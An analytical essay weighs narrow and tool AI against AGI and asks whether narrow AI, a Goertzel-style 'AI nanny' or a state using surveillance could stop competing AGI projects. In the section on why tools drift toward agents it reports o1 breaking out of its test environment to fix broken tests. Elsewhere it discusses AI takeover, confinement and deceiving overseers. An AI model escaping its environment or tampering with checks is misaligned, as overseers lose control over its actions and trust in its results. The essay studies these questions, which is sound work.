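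In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines the danger as AGI, which he describes as AI that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth and the ability to take on new tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). Humans have all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions can be general and competent but not autonomous. He thinks people can manage systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls tool AI, although systems with two need much more care.

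Aguirre would therefore permit more than narrow AI. He would allow general systems of roughly human ability, which his table of terms labels weak AGI, if people stay closely involved in what the systems do. His plan includes AGI if the term covers any machine with broad human-level ability.

He relies on liability law and limits on computation to prevent systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Developers of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability. Governments would also cap the computation behind any AI output at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in total and $10^{20}$ per second. OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, so the total cap leaves room for about fifty times as much. AlphaFold used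 about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, or about one five-millionth of the cap.

The cap leaves plenty of room for narrow AI, but it limits computation rather than breadth. A thousand systems the size of AlphaFold would together use a hundredth of GPT-4's training computation, however many fields they covered. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Aguirre mentions a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If general AI improved that fast, in five years $10^{27}$ operations would achieve what takes almost $10^{29}$ today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

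In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected powerful AI to grow out of ordinary software development as companies went on building AI services. In a 2018 EA Global talk with the same title, he described a service as doing something that someone wants in bounded time with bounded resources. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, because texts mention them, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. When someone needed a new service, other services would help to design, train and test it. The system that does a job would be separate from the system that improves it, and neither would have to rewrite itself.

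Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, and says "comprehensive" here means much the same as "general" in AGI. Together the services could eventually do every task, including AI research, at a superintelligent level. He thought this would leave little practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with its own goals, because the services would already supply what customers want, such as a spacecraft design or a diagnosis. His plan still requires general intelligence, but not in the form of such an agent.

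### How to tell whether a system is narrow

A rough measure of breadth starts with a long list of tasks that people do. A system's score $G$ is the share of them that it can do as well as a competent professional:

$$G = \frac{\text{tasks it does at professional level}}{\text{all tasks on the list}}.$$

A narrow system scores close to zero and an AGI close to one. Whoever writes the list of tasks has to decide how much tax law counts compared with carpentry, the kind of arbitrary choice Chilson and Schwitzgebel pointed out. The list should also group similar tasks, so that a chess program does not get separate credit for each of a thousand openings.

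The score leaves out learning. Suppose a user gives the system a new kind of task. If it becomes competent after some instructions and practice, it is general in a way that a fixed set of skills is not. If engineers have to collect data and train a new model, they supply most of the generality. DeepMind used the same learning method, MuZero, to master Go, chess and dozens of Atari games, but each trained network plays only one game. Aguirre lists MuZero as general-purpose, which is true of the method but not of any one network.

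| System | What it covers | New kinds of task | Still narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One task | No | Yes |
| Theorem prover | Problems that people can state formally | Only after someone translates them | Yes, while people do the translating |
| Coding agent | Most things that software can do | Often | No |
| A thousand narrow systems with a planner | Everything its parts cover, and combinations of them | If it can order new parts | Its parts are, but the whole is not |

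A theorem prover usually works in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Engineers can express many practical problems as theorems, such as whether a chip always multiplies correctly. Most of what nurses or diplomats do can't be usefully translated into Lean, so the prover remains narrow unless it can also decide what is worth proving and how to state it.

A coding agent can do many kinds of work by writing programs for them, even though programming seems to be its only job. It can write a statistical model to forecast sales, or train an image recognition model if it doesn't have one. Its underlying language model has usually been trained on enough text to discuss law and medicine too. A rule against AGI that exempted software tools could easily exempt a system that is both general and autonomous.

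The bundle is the most important case for Drexler's model. If each of a thousand systems covers a different thousandth of the list, no system scores above 0.001, but the bundle scores 1. Real jobs also combine tasks, and a thousand systems can be paired in 499,500 ways. Someone or something has to know which systems a job needs, what to pass between them and whether the result makes sense. If people do this, they supply the general intelligence and the systems remain tools. If a planner does it, the planner has to understand something about every field. If the planner can also order a new system whenever none fits, the bundle can learn as well, and the only reason left not to call it AGI is that it consists of many programs.

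*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay-prize entry, predicts that a thousand narrow networks would outperform one AGI with the same data and computing power. It argues that they would also be safe because developers freeze a network's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) before releasing it. A frozen network cannot form memories, so the essay concludes that it cannot keep track of a plan with several steps. But other software can save a record of each step and give it back to the network before the next one. Coding agents already carry out long plans this way, so frozen weights offer little protection.

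### What specialized and general systems have achieved

General models have recently overtaken specialized systems in some fields that once seemed to favour specialized systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, the systems solved four out of six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

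A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score. Both solved that year's geometry problem. Only five months earlier, DeepMind researchers had reported that two general models solved none of 50 past olympiad geometry problems, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42.

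Google had given Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so this was not purely a contest between breadth and specialization. Specialized provers also remained competitive. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the six problems in 2025, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them, whereas an expert has to read Gemini's line by line.

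In programming, a later OpenAI model outperformed the company's own specialized system. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained its model o1 further in programming and hand-wrote strategies for choosing which answers to submit. Under contest rules, this system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. The later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems without hand-written strategies, which would have won gold.

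Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, wants superintelligent systems that each serve a particular field and have limited autonomy. His main example in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* is medicine. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. These are the company's own figures, and the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet.

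MAI-DxO is also less narrow than it looks. It has a general language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge each other. In Microsoft's study, o3 solved 79% of the cases without the panel, and the panel added six or seven percentage points, so most of the ability came from a general model. In a cheaper setting, MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy while spending less than a third as much on tests. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, and it is hard to see how a narrow system could do that.

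Specialized systems do best where the data are physical measurements or the task rewards fast, exact search. GenCast, a DeepMind weather model published in December 2024, learned from four decades of weather records. It beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures of accuracy and can produce a fifteen-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. A chatbot's best way to make such a forecast is to run a program like GenCast. In chess, o3 won a tournament for general models in August 2025, but Magnus Carlsen guessed that its rating was about 1,200, which is weak for a club player. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500.

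The evidence supports von Wendt's plan best in fields such as structural biology and weather forecasting. In mathematics, programming and diagnosis, insisting on narrow AI may now mean accepting worse results or hiding a general model inside a specialized product. General models can also use specialized ones, such as AlphaFold or a chess program, without having to outperform them.

### Why users may prefer agents

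In the early debate about tool AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action even in an AGI. In his view, a tool was safe because it left the action to people, so it did not have to be narrow.

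Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will lose to agents. People do not want directions for their own sake; they want to arrive. Keeping a person in charge of each action also limits how fast the whole process can become. If a person's part takes a fraction $f$ of the original time and AI makes the rest $k$ times faster, the process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}.$$

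If a person's part of a task takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Humans may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, good players once won by choosing between the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

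Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well once it has learned when other actions are useless. When they are useful, it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next or how long to think. A medical trial that adapts to early results can often reach an answer with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan, and a learning system also benefits from adapting to what it has learned so far.

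One reply is that much of a modern system's ability comes from training a large model to predict fixed data. Agents could specialize in acting and rely on these passive models for most of the thinking. This is a fair point about where the intelligence comes from, but it also makes it harder to keep tools from being turned into agents, because a fairly simple program can give a passive language model access to a computer and prompt it repeatedly for the next action.

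The tool might itself recommend being allowed to act. If someone asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act, according to *Tools want to become agents*. To suggest this, the tool would need only an accurate view of what it could do, not a wish for freedom. Companies also have a reason to build agents, since their customers want them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. In one of its examples, o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

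Drexler agrees that speed can push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI in markets and on battlefields. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. A government can spend a month reviewing an energy plan without losing much. But if its advisers almost never find a mistake in the AI's plans, the review starts to seem unnecessary.

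Aguirre does not rely on the market to choose tools. Under his liability rules, which could include criminal charges for executives, a slower tool might be the cheaper product. Branwen's argument shows why these rules would need constant enforcement, since anyone who broke them could gain an advantage, but it does not show that this would be a bad world.

### When services join up

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo responds to Drexler's services model. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He also argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write the essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another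 wrote about them.

Ngo also worried about the planner that assigns work to all the other services. It needs broad knowledge and has to follow long projects to the end, and if it has goals, it can use every service to pursue them. He imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and it may end up with one combined system instructed to maximize shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

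Developments since 2019 partly support both Drexler and Ngo. Drexler doubted that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Driving still relies mainly on specialized systems, but single language models now converse, translate, program and solve olympiad problems, which is closer to what Ngo expected. But people first encountered powerful AI as a service that answered requests, not as an independent agent, and Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing this. Companies sell many such services, but these run on a few very large models. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, notes that he says little about some important questions, including the trend towards very large models and what happens when people do want agents.

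Drexler wrote that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a network of services might start to behave like an agent even if nobody intended it. To reduce this risk, he proposed that developers limit what each part of the network knows and remembers, test parts separately, and have independently built systems check each other's work. These measures are harder to apply to one large model that does everything.

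Aguirre would allow combined systems if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together, even if keeping the parts' communication readable to humans makes it less efficient. For systems that act on their own, he wants a numerical guarantee of how likely they are to exceed their limits, and ideally a mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Proving that people will always be able to switch off a large AI system is far beyond this, though he hopes AI will help to write such proofs.

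### Problems that cross fields

Some tasks that look narrow require general knowledge when something unusual happens. Staying in a lane takes little of it, but a driver who sees a ball roll into the road should expect a child to follow. Aguirre acknowledges that self-driving cars have been difficult because they need extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough. He suggests a compromise: using half of a fixed amount of computing power for general training and half to make the system excellent at a few tasks. The system would be superhuman in its own field and have near-human general knowledge. It would probably be safer than a superhuman generalist, but it would no longer be narrow.

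Research often requires someone to notice that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. Aguirre answers that millions of people can already do this. He thinks nuclear physics needs better tools for its physicists rather than an AI physicist. A biologist who gets a protein structure in minutes can spend the saved months on questions that connect biology to chemistry or medicine.

How much we lose by relying on narrow AI alone depends on where the delays are. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test in animals and people. A narrow system that found the molecule instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. An AGI that did the same would save no more time, unless it could also predict the effects in patients well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials. Pure mathematics doesn't require trials, so an AGI that replaced human mathematicians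 could speed up research enormously.

Society has also hardly begun to use the AI it already has. Aguirre cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-era language models could power 20 or 30 years of very strong economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. If Webb is right, society would lose little ordinary prosperity over a generation by giving up AGI. However, those models are general-purpose, so his estimate supports Aguirre's proposal for tool AI much more than it supports relying on narrow systems alone.

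### Dangerous tools and the cost of waiting

A narrow system without any goals can still do terrible harm in the wrong hands. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that they had taken a program designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours, it generated designs for 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, which would have required further skill and equipment.

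Von Wendt accepted that narrow AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or run a dystopia. He argued that controlling it mostly means controlling the people who develop and use it, which is difficult but probably not impossible. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download. Drexler adds a danger that better security would not prevent, namely services that please people while harming them, such as addictive games and flattering falsehoods.

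These dangers weaken the claim that narrow AI is safe, but a general agent could create most of them too and might be impossible to stop. Narrow AI is therefore the safer option unless AGI would also provide a much better defence. Aguirre thinks today's institutions, helped by AI tools, can probably manage tools of roughly present-day power, although he answers only "maybe" to the question of whether the tools are manageable.

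If AGI has some great benefit that tools cannot provide, Aguirre would rather wait until people can build it safely. He argues that almost everyone would still share in the benefits after a delay, whereas a disaster could be permanent. This is too optimistic about a long delay, because about 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7%, die each year. Suppose that a successful AGI would end all deaths at once and that narrow AI would prevent none. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance that AGI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Narrow AI that prevented some deaths during the delay would lower that threshold.

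## Could narrow AI stop competing AI projects?

Giving up AGI keeps people safe only if everyone gives it up, so several writers have proposed using AI to find secret projects and shut them down. This section does not consider whether anyone has the right to do this or whether a treaty would work better. The task requires finding the projects, judging which are dangerous, stopping them, and continuing to do so for decades. Narrow AI can already help with some of this, but people still supply most of the judgement.

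### Finding and judging the projects

Large AI projects need hardware that is hard to hide. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, from about 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger counted around 200 chip factories worldwide and put the number of large data centres, supercomputers and internet hubs in the thousands. Closing the factories would cut off the supply of new computers, but Turchin and Denkenberger thought enough computers probably already existed to build a powerful AI. Anyone enforcing a ban would therefore also have to monitor existing machines.

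Narrow programs can do much of this watching. Image-recognition programs can find large buildings in satellite photographs, and programs like those banks use to detect fraud can search sales and electricity records for unusual patterns. Other programs track people. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes how police in New Orleans used software from the company Palantir to identify potential criminals from their activity on social networks, and how the Chinese company SenseTime stored data on hundreds of millions of faces. Turchin thinks similar software could identify researchers who work on forbidden AI.

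Illicit projects would be rare, which makes even a very accurate program raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a government checks 100,000 sites, of which 10 hide an illicit project. Its program detects 99% of the illicit projects and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sites. On average, one check produces

$$10 \times 0.99 = 9.9 \text{ true alarms and } 99{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 100 \text{ false ones.}$$

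Only about one alarm in eleven is real. This is acceptable if an alarm leads to a visit from inspectors, who can leave if they find nothing. If it leads to sabotage, about ten innocent sites are sabotaged for every guilty one. There is also about a 10% chance that the program misses at least one of the ten projects. These error rates are guesses, because nobody has examples of secret AGI projects on which to train or test a detector.

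Inspectors then have to work out what each suspicious site is doing, because the same chips could be training a weather model, a legal chatbot or a forbidden AGI. If the law caps the amount of computation, as Aguirre proposes, a narrow program can check whether a site has exceeded the cap. But a cap also prohibits large systems that are harmless and allows small ones that are dangerous.

To judge how dangerous a project is, someone has to read the code, understand the researchers' ideas and predict what the finished system could do. A program trained on past projects would recognize similar ones but could miss new designs, which might be the most important to catch. Human experts can review the projects if there aren't too many. If reviewing each of the 110 alarms took five experts two weeks, the government would need about two dozen experts working full time for a year.

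### Stopping them for decades

Police can enforce the ban on their own government's territory by cutting off a site's power and taking away its chips, without help from AI. Stopping a project in a country that refuses to cooperate is much harder. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, software that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme. It was narrow in that it did one job, and its makers had supplied all the general judgement in advance by choosing the target and designing the software for it.

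Stuxnet did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and an AI project could be even harder to destroy for good because people can copy its code and trained models to other computers. Turchin and Denkenberger thought even destroying most of the world's electronics would probably only postpone the problem, since a civilization that recovered could build AI again. Such destruction could also cause mass starvation.

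A lasting ban therefore depends on catching one attempt after another. Let $m$ be the chance of missing any one attempt. If there are five attempts a year and each has the same chance of escaping notice, the chance of missing none in $T$ years is

$$(1-m)^{5T}.$$

| Chance of missing each attempt | None missed in 10 years | None missed in 30 years | None missed in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 22% | Less than 0.01% |
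| 0.1% | 95% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 90% |

With a miss rate of 1%, the ban would probably fail within 30 years, even though that rate would be excellent for most kinds of police work. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% would raise the chance of catching every attempt in that time from 22% to 86%.

Failing to detect a secret project would not always be a disaster, because many such projects would fail anyway. If only one undetected project in ten went on to produce a dangerous AI, inspectors who missed 1% of projects would still give the world an 86% chance of avoiding one for 30 years. Inspectors might also get several chances to find a project that takes years. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of projects would together miss 0.1%. However, the checks would probably not be independent, since a laboratory that has learned to disguise its electricity use this year can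 do the same next year.

The number of attempts could also grow as the technology gets cheaper. If the number starts at five a year and doubles every decade, there will be 350 attempts in 30 years instead of 150. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being missed, the chance of catching them all is only 70%.

Narrow programs would need regular retraining to keep up with new ways of building and hiding AI, and someone would have to notice when the programs stopped working. Fewer alarms could mean that fewer people are trying to build AGI or that they have become better at hiding it, and the detector's output can't be used to distinguish the two. Whoever runs the system for 30 years needs enough general judgement to suspect that projects are being hidden and look for evidence in places the program doesn't cover.

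### Goertzel's AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, proposed giving the whole task to an AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The AI would protect humanity from its own technology while people worked out how to bring about a positive singularity. Goertzel called it an AI nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

This nanny would not be narrow. Goertzel described it as only mildly superhuman, but suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it explicit goals and strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work, help abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid actions that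 a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them. It would also have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience.

Goertzel did not think governments could stop competing AI projects on their own. He expected technology to keep advancing whatever they decided, and to let smaller and less skilled groups do increasing damage while humans became less able to monitor them. He also thought a permanent ban on new technology was undesirable. Since nobody knew how to build a reliably Friendly AI, he preferred to build the nanny, which would be easier and would buy time. He viewed it much as he viewed government, which he disliked but considered necessary.

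Goertzel developed the idea of an AI nanny in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happened in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that humans or human-level AIs had stopped trying to create much greater intelligence. Goertzel offered the nanny as one way this could happen, and allowed for a version that would prevent the singularity forever.

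One of Goertzel's critics asked how the nanny would recognize a project to build something smarter than itself. Goertzel compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. If he is right, a superhuman general intelligence could judge unfamiliar projects much better than narrow programs or human inspectors could. But the comparison works only while the people being supervised have no help from anything much smarter than themselves.

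Another critic said setting up the nanny would take a world government. Goertzel largely agreed, saying that either one party would have to install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did at the time. He thought both were conceivable, and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the dangers.

The nanny's goals could also conflict. For most of the 200 years, it would have to treat any AI smarter than itself as a threat, and then recognize one as its rightful successor. People would need to design and test that successor in the meantime, while a machine instructed to prevent dangerous AI watched them. And if a large majority of humans wanted AGI after fifty years, the nanny would have to choose between its mandate and its inhibition against doing what most people oppose.

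Goertzel did not expect the nanny to become greedy, because he regarded corruption by power as a fact about human psychology. This reasonably answers the fear that a machine would abandon good goals for selfish ones, but it does not help if the goals were wrong from the start. He proposed that the nanny listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. He admitted that it could misunderstand this instruction too, and that the problem had no perfect solution.

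Goertzel was more confident that engineers could turn an AGI into a nanny if its design stated its goals explicitly, as his own research did. He thought it might be much harder with a system modelled closely on the brain, whose designers did not understand how it represented things. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks whose goals developers cannot read off or directly edit, so by his reasoning they would be poorly suited to becoming nannies.

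### A state with narrow AI

Turchin thought Goertzel's nanny would be too intelligent to control. He assumed, pessimistically, that nobody could make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and looked for the simplest AI that could prevent one. He concluded that a state could do it with narrow AI, and outlined a plan with four steps:

1. The state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals, and knows that it has done so.
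2. It uses this advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, which he calls AI police, to watch for forbidden AI research and other threats to humanity.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin presented this plan as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not as a recommendation, and said that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral. He much preferred that all countries form a United Nations committee to prevent global risks. But he thought this unlikely without some obvious warning, such as a dangerous pandemic, and believed that even the committee would need AI police.

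The plan uses narrow AI to strengthen an already powerful organization. Turchin thought this would most likely be the secret service of a nuclear superpower, probably the American National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart. It would have money, data, skilled mathematicians and access to the state's other weapons. It could learn from published AI research without publishing its own. The agency's staff would supply the general intelligence, and their programs would search data, break codes or compare strategies.

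Turchin's best historical example is the machine that Alan Turing helped design to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. It did only one job, but it gave the Allies a large advantage in information. The Allies also had good reason to believe they were ahead, because the Germans would have switched to stronger ciphers if they had known how easily such machines could break theirs. By contrast, the United States had a real lead in nuclear weapons in the 1940s, but vague Soviet claims in 1947 made it harder to be sure of that lead.

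A state that overestimates its lead could start a world war, so Turchin thought it would have to begin with surveillance to find out what its rivals could do. An advantage in surveillance would also be the easiest to turn into AI police, because a system that can discover military secrets can also look for secret laboratories. A program that is only good at planning nuclear strategy would be useless for police work, so once its owners had won, they would quickly have to find another way to police AI projects.

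He expected any decisive advantage from narrow AI to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year. The state would have to take over the world and set up its AI police before a rival caught up. The police would then have to work for decades, so the plan depends much more on what the state does with its lead than on the AI that produced it.

Turchin and Denkenberger warn that deliberately building an AI to take control of the world might provoke other states to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Even a plan to build one could attract the attention of foreign intelligence services. A project meant to reduce the danger from AI could therefore cause a catastrophe before it stopped any competing projects.

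Success would bring other dangers. A state that took over the world would probably do so for nationalist reasons and might take little interest in AI safety, although Turchin expected it to control other AI projects once it had seen how powerful even narrow AI could be. Officials could also use the system to enrich themselves or stay in power. Turchin was especially worried that the AI police would be least likely to watch the people who run it. He suggested that a decentralized system, in which everyone could monitor everyone else, might avoid this, but did not explain how to build one.

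Turchin's plan also relied on a trend that has since changed. He wrote that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, so states could use narrow systems first. General models have now overtaken narrow ones in fields such as programming, so a state seeking a decisive advantage would probably use them too. It would then have to control the kind of system Turchin hoped to avoid.

### An upload in charge

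Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* describes another kind of nanny, in which a copied human mind makes the decisions. He argues that an upload would have human values, understand instructions in context and fail in familiar ways. He suggests choosing someone with long training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety who would not mind having many copies or being restarted often. He and Denkenberger called such a ruler an "AI king".

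The upload would have to be powerful enough to govern the world but unable to turn itself into a superintelligence. Turchin thought this was possible because a brain is too large and complex for its owner to redesign. He estimated that running an upload a thousand times faster would improve its performance only by about the logarithm of a thousand, which is 3 in base 10 or about 7 for the natural logarithm. That estimate seems low for police work, since an upload running at that speed would have almost three years to think about each day's alarms.

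That speed would also require many more chips. If one upload at normal speed takes 20,000 chips, one running a thousand times faster would take 20 million, or half of the world supply forecast for the end of 2026. A slower upload would need fewer chips, but it would be little better at the job than an ordinary human official with good software.

The objections Turchin himself lists include abuse of power, copying errors, and the chance that an upload would feel like a prisoner or a slave. He replied that a faulty upload would be unlikely to kill everyone immediately, so its operators could test it and correct mistakes. He added that surrounding narrow AI systems could restrain bad behaviour. But laboratory tests can't show how an upload would behave after ten years of ruling the world.

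He accepted that uploading was far behind other AI research and looked for quicker substitutes. One was a machine that copies the functions of each part of the brain without copying its neurons, but he noticed that a simple and effective version would be the sort of general AI he wanted to prevent. The other was a group of people with narrow AI inside an organization such as the National Security Agency. The upload plan therefore becomes either a plan for AGI or his plan for a state with narrow AI.

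### Strong enough to work and safe enough to use

All these plans face the same dilemma. Let $c_{\text{job}}$ be the lowest ability at which an AI could stop competing projects, and $c_{\text{safe}}$ the highest ability at which people could safely rely on it. A suitable AI can exist only if

$$c_{\text{job}} \leq c_{\text{safe}}.$$

In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that making an AI nanny safe would mean solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI. If they are right, a nanny as powerful as Goertzel's could not be built safely until Friendly AI was almost achievable, so building one would gain very little time.

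A machine instructed to "prevent anyone from building AGI" could obey by destroying every computer or imprisoning every programmer. Its makers can forbid these two actions, but they cannot list every other harmful way to obey. They would have to give the machine a good understanding of what people value and make sure it acted on that understanding even when it had great power, both of which are central problems of Friendly AI.

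Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a nanny could be harder to build than a Friendly AI that keeps its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. He is probably right that the nanny would be easier, since it would not have to redesign itself, but Muehlhauser and Salamon need only show that it would not be much easier. How much easier it would be also depends on what the nanny has to do. Goertzel wanted his to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. A nanny that only stopped AI projects would need fewer goals and less power, and would have fewer ways to go wrong.

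Turchin and Denkenberger hoped to find a "Goldilocks" path, with a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. They described four levels of nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network that enforces a ban without much intelligence. The second is a large AI that relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning, and an upload might replace or direct this AI. The third is a network of narrow AIs that acts as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's mildly superhuman nanny.

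A surveillance system that only flags suspicious sites is safe in the sense that it cannot take over the world. Its worst technical failures are false alarms and missed projects. But the officials who respond to its alarms can misuse it, and they must make the hardest judgements because the system is too limited to make them. Giving the system more of those judgements would reduce the need to trust officials, but only by requiring more trust in the system.

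How capable the enforcers' AI must be also depends on what everyone else has. Inspectors with simple software might be able to enforce a ban if nobody has anything better. If laboratories already have general AI systems that can improve algorithms and help hide projects, the enforcers will need stronger systems too. A ban is therefore easier to police if it begins early and keeps the permitted systems weak, but governments have less reason to accept one before the danger is obvious.

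### Pivotal acts with a weak AI

Yudkowsky denies that a weak, safe AI could perform the pivotal act that is needed. The *Pivotal act* article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed much of the material on AI, deliberately limits the term to actions that change the outcome on an astronomical scale. Reducing unemployment would not count, even if it helped the economy, which made countries friendlier, which might slow an AI arms race. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that many people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

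By this standard, shutting down one illicit laboratory would not be pivotal if another could replace it the following year, but reliably stopping every such laboratory until someone had solved the safety problem would be. The action also has to lead to something better than another race. In a 2024 post listed on LessWrong's page on pivotal acts, Thomas Cederborg argued that shutting down all competing projects might not gain much time, because the remaining project could still face internal pressure to hurry.

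In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had named a weak pivotal act because none exists. Such an act would require an AI weak enough to be safe without special precautions but able to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people cannot already do without the AI. Andrew Critch opposes plans for a single laboratory to perform a pivotal act, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he quotes the claim and says he believes it is correct. He thinks it would be safer for many institutions to reach the same result together.

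The third condition limits the claim. The claim would still hold if governments could stop all dangerous AI projects with inspectors and today's narrow programs, because they would not have to wait for a new AI. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt, so he clearly does not think people without AGI are powerless. But he denies that a laboratory could build a weak, harmless AI that would then remove the danger for everyone.

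It is hard to prove that no such AI is possible. One LessWrong commenter proposed confining a general model to a computer with no outside connections and having it write a textbook on how to make AI safe. The book would equal 20 years of work by ten of the world's best mathematicians, and human experts would check it. The commenter thought there should be a range of ability where an AI is intelligent enough to write the book but not good enough at deception to fool the experts. This is more plausible for mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But the book would also have to explain why the proofs apply to a real AI and real human values, and a computer can't check that explanation in the same way.

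Bensinger guesses, more tentatively, that a pivotal act needs AGI, but perhaps one confined to a subject such as low-level physics. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because an AI that reasons about only one subject can still be very powerful. The restriction would give the operators the capability they need while leaving the AI ignorant of the people it might otherwise manipulate. In terms of the dilemma, it could raise $c_{\text{safe}}$ without reducing the AI's ability to do the job.

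A commenter on the EA Forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* similarly suggests hiding enough facts about the physical world and human biology from an AI to keep it from taking over. People would give the AI only the information it needed for a useful answer, and would use only answers they could test or verify.

Keeping an AI from learning about people would be difficult with current methods, because companies train their leading models on enormous amounts of human writing. Engineers would have to train a new system on carefully chosen data, which might make it much less capable. The AI could also learn about people from the questions it is given. If someone asks for a sensor that can find hidden computers, a good general reasoner could infer that somebody is hiding computers and that somebody else wants to stop them.

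Advances in physics would also solve only part of the problem. A better sensor could help inspectors find a project, and some other invention might help stop it, but neither would show whether a program is dangerous. The operators could avoid having to judge this by stopping all large-scale computing, but that would do enormous harm. Otherwise, they would need people or another AI to judge what each project was doing.

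### The cyber evidence of 2026

Stopping a distant project could involve breaking into its computers, so recent tests of hacking ability give some evidence about how strong and how safe such an AI might be. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results on its cyber tasks that were ahead of the trend since 2024. This progress came from general-purpose models.

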